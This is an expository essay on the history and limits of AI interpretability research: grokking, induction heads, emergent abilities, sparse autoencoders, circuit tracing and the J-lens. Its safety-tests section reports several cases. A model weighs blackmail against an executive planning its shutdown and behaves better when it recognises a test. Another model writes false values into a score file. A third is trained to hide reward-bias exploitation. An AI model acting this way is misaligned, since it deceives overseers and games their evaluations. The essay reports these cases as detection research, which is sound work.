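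*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* used a program similar to AlphaGo Zero to analyse human Go games from the past 300 years. It reports that human moves matched the program's choices more and more often over the centuries, with a steep rise after 2017. Since the slow rise began before such programs existed, people were already moving towards similar play without copying them, and they might eventually have discovered some of the ideas that seemed alien in 2016.

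Go players therefore adapted quickly, but their improvement had levelled off within two years, and they remained far weaker than the programs. The case suggests that people can learn part of a superhuman system's knowledge even after a sudden change, but it gives no reason to think they can learn all of it.

### What makes board games an easy case

The rules of chess and Go don't change, so a good idea from AlphaZero is as useful today as it was in 2017. Players can test an idea by playing on to see who wins, and they can study the same position as often as they like. An AI's plan for running a company has none of these advantages. Its results may take years to appear, and nobody can replay the same year with a different plan.

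Researchers also had plenty of time to study AlphaZero, which stayed the same while they worked. It appeared in 2017, and the first version of the grandmaster study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), came out about six years later, in October 2023. An earlier attempt might have worked, but if general AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 260,000-fold over a six-year delay. AlphaZero also had no reason to hide its plans from people, whereas a general AI system might.

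These advantages may explain why there are so few similar cases. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare case in which strategies discovered by machines have changed how people solve problems. Schut and colleagues note that in other fields, people might need a new language before they could discuss a machine's concepts.

### Why a different mind might share human concepts

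John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect fewer alien concepts. A room contains an enormous number of air molecules, each with its own position and speed. Predicting how the air will affect things elsewhere takes only a few facts, such as its temperature and pressure, because the other details quickly get lost in noise. Wentworth suggests that most things have short summaries of this kind, that people's everyday concepts are largely such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind would learn the same ones.

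If he is right, an AI would have a concept of a tree because trees are a recurring pattern in the world, not because people told it about them. Interpretability researchers could then expect to find many familiar concepts even in a powerful system with an unfamiliar design.

Other concepts depend more on human minds. Betrayal, for example, makes sense only among beings with expectations and loyalties. An AI that works with people would probably need the concept to predict what they will do, but an AI that designs materials might not. Many of the things people value involve concepts like betrayal, so the hypothesis may be least reliable for the concepts that matter most to safety.

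The evidence for shared concepts is also limited to concepts that people can recognize. People notice that a network has a concept of a tree because they have one themselves. If the world contained other patterns that were just as useful but beyond human understanding, nobody would notice that an AI had found them.

This also affects the rising part of Olah's curve, which suggests that an AI must pass through human concepts on its way to better ones. But there may be many other sets of concepts about as useful as the human set, and an AI could go from weak to superhuman through one of them without ever being easy for people to understand.

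*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that whether an AI's concepts become alien to people depends on the type of concept. For things people can see, such as dogs, there may be no better way to classify them than by the features people already use. People today have much the same concept of a dog as the ancient Greeks did, but very different concepts of fundamental physics. The essay therefore predicts that theoretical and mathematical concepts will become alien once AI passes human level, as will specialised concepts invented for a particular purpose, such as those of chess. The grandmaster study found some support for the prediction about specialised concepts, although its new concepts were close enough to existing ones for experts to begin using them.

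### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as AI models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To measure this, they compared which things different models represent as similar, and found that image models and language models agree more as they get larger.

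Comparing an image model with a language model is difficult because their internal numbers have nothing obvious in common. The researchers get around this by comparing neighbours. They take a set of pictures with captions, give the pictures to the image model and the captions to the language model, and find the k items that each model places closest to a given item. The score for item i is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

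score(i) = (number of neighbours that both models list for i) ÷ k

Huh and colleagues compare the ten closest neighbors (k = 10) that each model gives an item. If three of the same pictures are among the ten closest to a picture of a beach in both models, that picture scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across all items.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) objects that two models can score far above chance on this measure and still agree very little. With 1,000 other items, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their ten neighbours by chance. With a million, they would share about 0.001%. A score of 1% on the larger set would be a thousand times higher than chance, but the models would still disagree about 99% of the neighbours. The paper treats an overlap of about 1% as a sign of partial, coarse agreement, not convergence.

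*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the falling scores to the test becoming harder as the collection grows. In a larger collection, the ten pictures closest to the beach are much closer to it. Two models might agree that beaches resemble other beaches but disagree about which of 5,000 beaches is the best match.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a narrower "Aristotelian" version in which models converge only on which items are close neighbours. After the similarity scores were corrected, larger models still agreed more about neighbours, but the increase mostly disappeared on a measure that compares how all the items relate to one another, including distant ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the correction may have caused this disappearance, because it was applied to the best match among all the models' layers, which can remove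 the increase on its own. It therefore remains unclear whether models converge on the overall arrangement of items.

In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reported that AI models converge on more than which items are close neighbours. It compared the models' spanning trees, which link all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length. More capable models had more similar trees, but the agreement weakened as the test required distances to match more exactly.

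But a shortest spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links repeat the neighbour test. *From Plato to Aristotle*, published the following month, measured the overlap between trees and found that it mostly repeated the overlap between nearest neighbours. The trees therefore add little evidence of wider convergence.

The best-supported claim is only that more capable models tend to agree more about which items are most alike. This could still help interpretability, because a tool that works on one model would be more likely to work on the next. It would not guarantee that people understand either model, since all the models could converge on the same concept, one alien to people. The unmatched neurons in Dravid and colleagues' study also suggest that some of what models learn may not converge at all.

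### Whether agreement comes from the world or from human data

Models may also agree because they learn from the same people. A language model has to predict what people write, so it needs something like the concepts they use. People also wrote the captions that researchers use to compare image and language models, and they described what they found worth mentioning. Agreement from shared data could look just like agreement from the structure of the world.

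The difference matters because companies increasingly train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a working program or a correct proof. If training on human text keeps a model's concepts familiar to people, that influence could weaken as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training. Reinforcement learning would favor keeping a human concept only if it helped the model earn rewards.

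AlphaZero is the best available test of this argument because it learned by reinforcement alone, without human data. McGrath and colleagues chose it partly because earlier networks with readable concepts had all learned from human data. They still found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, so human data cannot be the only source of shared concepts.

But chess may be unusually favourable here too. A program that ignores the value of its pieces will lose, so the rules push every strong player towards the concept of material. A model rewarded for profitable trades has no similar pressure to learn a human concept of fairness. AlphaZero also matched Stockfish's measure of threats less closely late in training, with no human data to keep the two similar.

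Even in chess, repeating the same training can produce systems that prefer different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and examined a well-known opening in which experts consider two replies for Black equally good. Two of the trained systems gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a similar probability to the alternative. This suggests that chance can decide which of several equally good solutions a system learns, although the result concerns preferences for moves rather than concepts.

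Unlike AlphaZero, language models usually learn from human text before reinforcement learning, so they start it with many human concepts. Researchers can compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, with a familiar starting point for tracing any changes.

Even a partial change in a model's concepts could make many of its decisions hard to interpret. If 95% of the concepts remained familiar and each decision drew on 30 of the model's concepts at random, about 79% of decisions would involve at least one unfamiliar concept. Real decisions don't draw on concepts at random, and many unfamiliar concepts might make little difference to the result, but researchers would have to examine them to find out.

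## 2022: abilities that appear suddenly, and the internal changes that come before them

AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts in a short period early in training. Language models can also gain abilities suddenly, during a training run or from one model size to the next. If gradual internal changes come before these jumps, researchers who watch a model's computations might predict a new ability before it appears in tests. Much of the work on this question goes back to two phenomena described in 2022, grokking and induction heads.

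### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables similar to multiplication tables. One table was for division modulo 97, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and counts from 96 back to 0, as a clock starts again after 12. The network was trained on half of the table and had to work out the other half. Each number was given as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

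After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network got almost all of the training half right. But it had only memorised those entries, because its accuracy on the other half was still no better than chance. The researchers kept training it anyway. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about step 100,000, but was close to perfect by about step one million. They called this delayed learning "grokking". Networks trained on less data took much longer to do well on unseen entries. On another table, where the network was trained on 25% to 30% of the entries, removing 1% of the training data made the typical wait 40% to 50% longer.

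Accuracy alone can't show whether the network found the rule suddenly or built it up gradually while still relying on memorised answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues answered this question for a similar task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) by working out the network's whole algorithm. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing.

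The network turns addition into rotation:

- It converts each number a into a position on a circle, which it stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and k is a whole number.
- It combines the positions of a and b using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb). This is like turning the circle by a and then by b, so full turns drop out automatically.
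- It gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network adds the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all reach their maximum together only at the right answer.

To check this explanation, the researchers measured the network's loss, the penalty that training reduces. For one question, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Removing any one of the five waves from the network's output raised the loss significantly. Keeping only the five waves lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

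Nanda and colleagues could then measure how much of the algorithm was present at each stage of training. They defined two such "progress measures." Restricted loss is the loss when only the five waves are kept, so it shows how well the algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five waves are removed, so it shows how well the network would do from memory.

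| Passes through the training data | Loss on unseen pairs | What was happening inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | The network memorised the training pairs. Excluded loss fell, but restricted loss stayed high. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | The network built the algorithm. Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Fell suddenly | The network removed its memorised answers. |

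The network therefore spent about 8,000 passes building an algorithm that did not show up in its test results. Those results jumped when the network dropped the memorised answers. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller, and the algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

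In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on tasks involving images, language and molecules, showing that it is not limited to arithmetic. They also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in narrow, closed tasks, and that nobody has shown that measurements of grokking carry over to training large language models.

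### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) examines a sudden change in ordinary language models. The attention part of each layer contains several "heads", which work in parallel and bring in information from different earlier tokens. The paper focuses on "induction heads", which complete repeated patterns. If a text has already mentioned "the Dursleys" and reaches "Durs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "leys".

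This takes two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head records at every position which token came just before it, so the position of "leys" stores the information that "Durs" preceded it. The induction head then finds an earlier position where the recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. The method works for any repeated sequence, including one that never appeared in the training data.

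The researchers suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the 500th token's loss was lower by less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. Since loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability. Models of many sizes ended with the same difference.

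Induction heads formed in the same short period, and the models' mistakes changed in a way that fits this explanation. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads caused the sudden improvement in in-context learning. One-layer models cannot combine heads from two layers, and they never showed the sudden change. When the researchers altered the attention calculation so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and in some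 cases came from only 15 snapshots of a training run.

Unlike the algorithm in the grokking experiment, induction heads appeared at the same time as the new behaviour, so watching for them would give little or no warning. A sudden change may also have gradual internal causes. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads developed this kind of behaviour gradually and their combined effects produced a sharp change.

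### The dispute over emergent abilities

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen within one training run. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compares finished models of different sizes. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

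They listed dozens of examples. In the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's language models from 2020, accuracy on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums stayed close to zero until models reached 13 billion parameters. Asking models to reason step by step before answering helped only at around 100 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

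The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while two older models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, did not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

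| Chance of getting each token right | Average loss per token | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |

As in the earlier example of a 50-step task, steady progress on each part produces a late jump in the whole, here from about 11% to about 60% in the last row. If each row were a larger model, a chart of the last column would look like an ability appearing suddenly. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers to addition problems and found that larger models got steadily more of the digits right.

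Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that loss on six of their tasks improved even among small models that still scored near chance. But they noted that many emergent abilities involve choosing from a few given answers, so errors do not build up over a long response.

Multiple-choice scores can still hide gradual progress, because a model gets no credit for the correct option until it ranks that option first. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested for this on two sets of exam questions by measuring the probability that models gave to the correct option. This probability can rise smoothly even when the score does not change, but it too stayed low until the model's overall loss on its training text fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. The same happened with another continuous measure of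 error.

Some tasks also have a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a task that requires following a chain of references to find information. A transformer can solve it only if it has enough layers, however its answers are scored. This is a counterexample to the claim that all jumps are illusions, but the task is artificial, and it doesn't show how many of the abilities on Wei's list have such thresholds. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all.

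Scoring also does not explain the sudden change in the grokking experiment. Loss on the unseen pairs, a continuous measure, also stayed high for thousands of passes and then fell suddenly.

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the jump may still matter. If breaking into a computer takes ten correct steps, an attempt that gets only nine right fails. An attacker whose success rate rises from 11% to 60% has become much more dangerous, even though each step improved by only 15 percentage points.

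Their argument suggests a way to predict such jumps. A researcher could track the accuracy of single steps, extend that trend to the next model, and calculate the chance of completing the whole task. But a small error in the forecast for one step becomes a large error for the whole task. Suppose the researcher expects 98% accuracy per step on a task with 100 steps, and could be wrong by one percentage point either way. The chance of success could then be anywhere from 5% to 37%. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they are not, since a model may notice a mistake and correct it.

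A model can also change how it computes even when its score changes smoothly. Nanda's network replaced memorised answers with trigonometry while its loss barely changed.

### Predicting a jump before it happens

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that predicting which abilities a model will gain is very difficult and probably impossible, because the only way to find out is to train it. However, Barez and colleagues describe a more encouraging method for predicting particular abilities. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depended on the amount of extra training, they could predict whether the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The method relies on behaviour, so it can work even if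 nobody understands the mechanism.

Researchers can use the settings of a training run to partly predict when induction heads will form. On one measure of when the heads form, formulas in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explained 76% to 93% of the variation in timing among runs not used to fit them. Leaving out model size made almost no difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a very simple version of the problem, the time until the heads form grows with the square of the length of the text the model reads at once, so doubling that length makes it about four times as long.

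These formulas give the same forecast for every run with the same settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict each run separately by watching the previous-token head, which performs the circuit's first step. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings except for the random starting point. The models learned to copy repeated patterns at different times, between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

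Howe's rule raised an alarm when a head in the first layer began to attend strongly enough to the previous token. The alarm typically came 975 steps before the ability, and networks that triggered it earlier almost always gained the ability earlier. A rule based on the loss curve ranked the networks equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, so in effect it detected the jump as it began.

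Howe then tested the rule on new networks without changing it, predicting that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right for all 10 networks with a wider design and for 9 of 10 networks that learned a different artificial language. The rule raised no alarms in six control runs where the network had no chance to learn the ability.

The rule failed in two later experiments designed to break it. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all 10 runs where the copying ability could not develop. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well as the internal one removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, which predicts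 that the ability will arrive at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the ability should arrive around step 5,950, with a predicted range of 5,550 to 6,800. This version was right in all five runs of a new test.

If the same proportion held for large models, abilities that appear later in training would come with more warning. In a 100-day run, an ability that appeared on day 90 would come with about two weeks' notice. Induction heads, which form after about 1% to 2% of training in large models, would come with only four to eight hours' notice. But nobody has shown that the proportion holds beyond Howe's experiments, which cover one ability in very small networks. Howe also worked alone and kept the record of the predictions, which no outside body verified.

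### Precursors found in hindsight

Howe knew to watch the previous-token head because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out how induction heads operate. Nanda and colleagues likewise could calculate restricted loss only after training, because they found the five values of k in the finished network. They also tried a less specific measure of whether the network was concentrating on any few waves. This measure rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss was falling too. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

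Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for early warnings was found in retrospect. In one of their examples, a model developed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure before it improved on a grammar test, and suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. This is good evidence that the patterns mattered and that a warning was possible in principle. But the researchers already knew which ability they were interested in and searched earlier snapshots of the model for signs of it.

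Some methods try to avoid this dependence. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, group pieces of text by how the model's loss on them changes during training. They found frequent sudden improvements on particular kinds of text that the smooth average over all text had hidden. Their method doesn't require anyone to choose an ability in advance, but it identifies breakthroughs only after they have happened.

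Howe tested a more ambitious alarm on networks that grok, using general properties of their internal activity and no knowledge of the algorithm. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But in a follow-up test it raised false alarms on networks that never learned the rule, and it was responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training. A simpler alarm based on the overall size of the weights also worked on ordinary runs but failed when the training method changed. The signals that held up best were tied to a known mechanism.

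Howe points out that most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor, and that a company training a leading model has only one run to observe, not thirty. Still, once an ability appears in one model, developers can study that model to find what came before the ability, then watch for it in the next model. If several new abilities suddenly appeared at once, developers would have no earlier example to study.

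Even an earlier example may mislead researchers if the next model does the same task differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes research by Zhong and colleagues in which some transformers learned modular addition with a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles how people read a clock, and others with a "Pizza" algorithm, which was unfamiliar but which researchers could still work out. An alarm designed for one algorithm might miss the other.

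## 2022 to 2026: how far analysis of internal computation has kept up

Researchers could identify the Clock and Pizza algorithms because each network was tiny and did only one task. A commercial language model uses the same neurons for a wide range of subjects, so researchers first have to work out which patterns of activity are meaningful.

Amodei writes that he, Olah and others began to study language models after leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic. They soon found mechanisms for copying and for continuing patterns, along with some neurons that each stood for a recognisable word or concept. But the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of things, because the model had more features than neurons. They called this superposition.

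### How superposition works

Suppose a model has two neurons but needs to represent three features: Texas, jazz and sarcasm. It can give each feature a direction in the plane formed by the two neurons, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Each neuron then helps represent at least two features, so someone who studies one neuron at a time will see a confusing mixture of features.

The model can still tell the features apart most of the time. If only Texas is active, at a strength of 1, the reading along the Texas direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. The model can treat negative readings as zero and get the right answer. If Texas and jazz are both active, their readings are only 0.5 each. But if each feature is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two of them coincide in only about 0.03% of texts, so the model can represent a third feature with only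 rare errors.

Sparse autoencoders, the small networks that Colin and colleagues used on image models, try to reverse this process. They rebuild each hidden state h from a long dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength (never negative), and b is a constant. The dictionary has far more entries than h has numbers. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

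(error in rebuilding h)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing h, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could reconstruct h from arbitrary mixtures with no particular meaning.

Neither term rewards a feature for being understandable to people or for being used by the original model. Researchers have to test for both afterwards, by reading the texts that activate the feature and by changing its strength.

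### Claude 3 Sonnet: a long list of features

In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and found over 30 million features. Some represented ideas much subtler than single words. Amodei's examples include literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and genres of music that express discontent. There were too many features to label by hand, so the researchers had an AI system examine them and describe what each one meant.

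The best-known intervention involved a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because the researchers made it much stronger than normal.

Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million features are at most 3% of the total. That percentage is a rough guess, since the number of concepts depends on how finely one divides them. A list of features also does not show how the model gets from one to the next.

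### Claude 3.5 Haiku: following the steps

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 added those steps. In circuit tracing, researchers replace the model's feed-forward parts with a substitute built from features, then run a single prompt through it. They hold the attention patterns fixed so that the contributions of earlier features to later ones simply add up. They can then calculate how much "Dallas" contributed to "Texas", and "Texas" to "Austin", and draw the result as a graph. Anything the substitute fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error.

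The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers intervene in the original, as they did when they replaced Texas with California. They also found circuits that share concepts between languages and circuits for planning rhymes. Although the model produces one word at a time, it chose the rhyming word in advance and wrote the line to end with it.

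Anthropic reported that circuit tracing gave its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come mostly from that quarter, and their explanations cover only part of the computation. The method holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Amodei wrote that his colleagues, working by hand, had found only a small number of circuits, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

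Anthropic also tested whether its tools could help find a hidden problem. One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability. This suggests that the tools help, but it doesn't show that the teams would have failed without them.

### Unspoken words in Claude Sonnet 4.5

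In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the internal representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. They did not try to list every feature. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated important tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Their tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when someone nudges each input. The researchers calculated the effect of a tiny change in the hidden state at one layer on the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones. They then averaged this over a thousand prompts:

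J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(l, t), for all positions t′ from t onwards

To read a hidden state at layer l, the method multiplies it by J(l) and uses the model's final table to turn the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words this state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it was doing in that prompt.

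The older method of reading a middle layer as if it were the last amounts to leaving J out. It works fairly well near the end of the model but gives unreadable results in earlier layers. The J-lens gives readable words from about a third of the way through the model.

In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens partway through the model. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that each had one unstated intermediate step. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new step in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

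The lens can also show the intermediate results of longer calculations. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

Swapping spider for ant might have changed the answer directly, if the spider direction contained a little of "8" and the ant direction a little of "6". In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth in the model. But swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model finds the animal first.

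About 25 J-lens directions are active at a typical position, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in these models' activity. Gurnee and colleagues call this readable part the J-space. A large share of the models' reasoning nevertheless depends on it. The researchers built representations of unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each into its J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest, which held most of the variation, did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the change from spreading into the J-space.

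They also tested what the model can do without the J-space. In one test, they gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced Spanish with French in the J-space. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across many layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, but the model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the tone of a text about as well as before.

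The lens works less well in other cases. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that exchanging France for China correctly changed the answers to four questions about the country. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the full study found that such exchanges succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the change was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly visible in the lens to begin with. The model may have done the computation outside the J-space or used a direction that the lens missed.

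### What the lens found in safety tests

The J-lens can reveal things that a model's output does not. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. While the model was reading the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It also wrote that the situation was a test in only 3% of runs, down from 71%.

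An evaluator who only watched the model's behaviour would have recorded a perfect score. The result shows that part of this good behaviour depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. But even without those directions, the model refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds, so most of it had another cause.

In another case, from a pre-release test, Opus 4.6 had the task of improving a system's performance score. It edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The researchers also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and hide this from users. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the model's task was to multiply 17 by 23. It showed neither word for a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the older method did not find either word in the model with the goal.

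These results are impressive, but the researchers knew what was wrong with the flawed models and which words to look for. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has only a list of words to interpret, and the list does not show how the words relate to each other. The same word can also mean different things. "Fake" appeared both when Sonnet 4.5 recognised an invented scenario and when Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug.

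The lens has a more serious limitation for finding alien concepts, because it can name a concept only if a single token stands for it. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words. A concept that people have no word for might appear as several loosely related words, or not appear. Gurnee and colleagues found readouts they could not make sense of, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they failed to recognise. The lens therefore can't show that a model has no alien concepts, since these would be among the hardest things for it to detect.

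Well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space entirely, as fluent Spanish does. This is one reason the researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous plan.

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His response appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Nanda repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, and found that the core claims held. But on some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, so the evidence for separate steps was less clear there.

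In his commentary, Nanda distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding its algorithm. The J-lens finds variables, so it can show that a model represents 21 and then 42, but not how the model multiplies. He expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, with many false alarms, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation.

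The lens's main advantage over circuit tracing is that it takes less work. A person needed hours to understand the circuits for one short prompt, whereas researchers calculate the lens's tables once, one per layer, and can then apply them to any text. Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough to calculate them. Researchers can now quickly read part of what a current commercial model is working with, including on long transcripts, though they can't yet explain most of its computation.

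### How long catching up has taken

The lag calculation at the start assumed that researchers need 12 months to understand a new model. The field's history gives a rough idea of the real figure. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) dates the transformer to 2017 and GPT-3, an early very large model, to 2020. The table compares these and two later changes with detailed studies of similar systems.

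| Change | First use | Internal account | Delay | What happened to the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2017 (Singh) | 2022: induction heads (Olsson and colleagues) | About 5 years | Researchers developed new mathematics and software for attention |
| Very large models | 2020: GPT-3 (Singh) | 2024: features in Claude 3 Sonnet; 2025: circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Amodei) | 4 to 5 years | Single neurons proved too mixed, so researchers adopted sparse autoencoders |
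| Reasoning models | September 2024: OpenAI's o1 | July 2026: unspoken steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Gurnee and colleagues) | 22 months | The older way of reading middle layers carried over, with a correction |
| Agents | February 2025: Anthropic's Claude Code | July 2026: readings from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (Gurnee and colleagues) | 17 months | The same lens worked without changes |

Every row involves a judgement about what counts. Amodei dates the first mathematical tools for transformers to 2021, which would shorten the first delay by a year. Companies had experimented with agents before Claude Code. Anthropic analysed a Claude model's internal activity during a safety audit in 2025, and counting this as an account of a reasoning model would cut the delay for reasoning models to about a year.

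The standard for interpretation also falls from one row of the table to the next. Olsson and colleagues explained how two attention heads complete a repeated pattern. Gurnee and colleagues could read concepts in Opus 4.6 while it acted as an agent, but they did not explain how it chose its actions, and most of their experiments on Sonnet 4.5 used short prompts without long written reasoning. If every row required an explained mechanism, the last two would still have no qualifying result.

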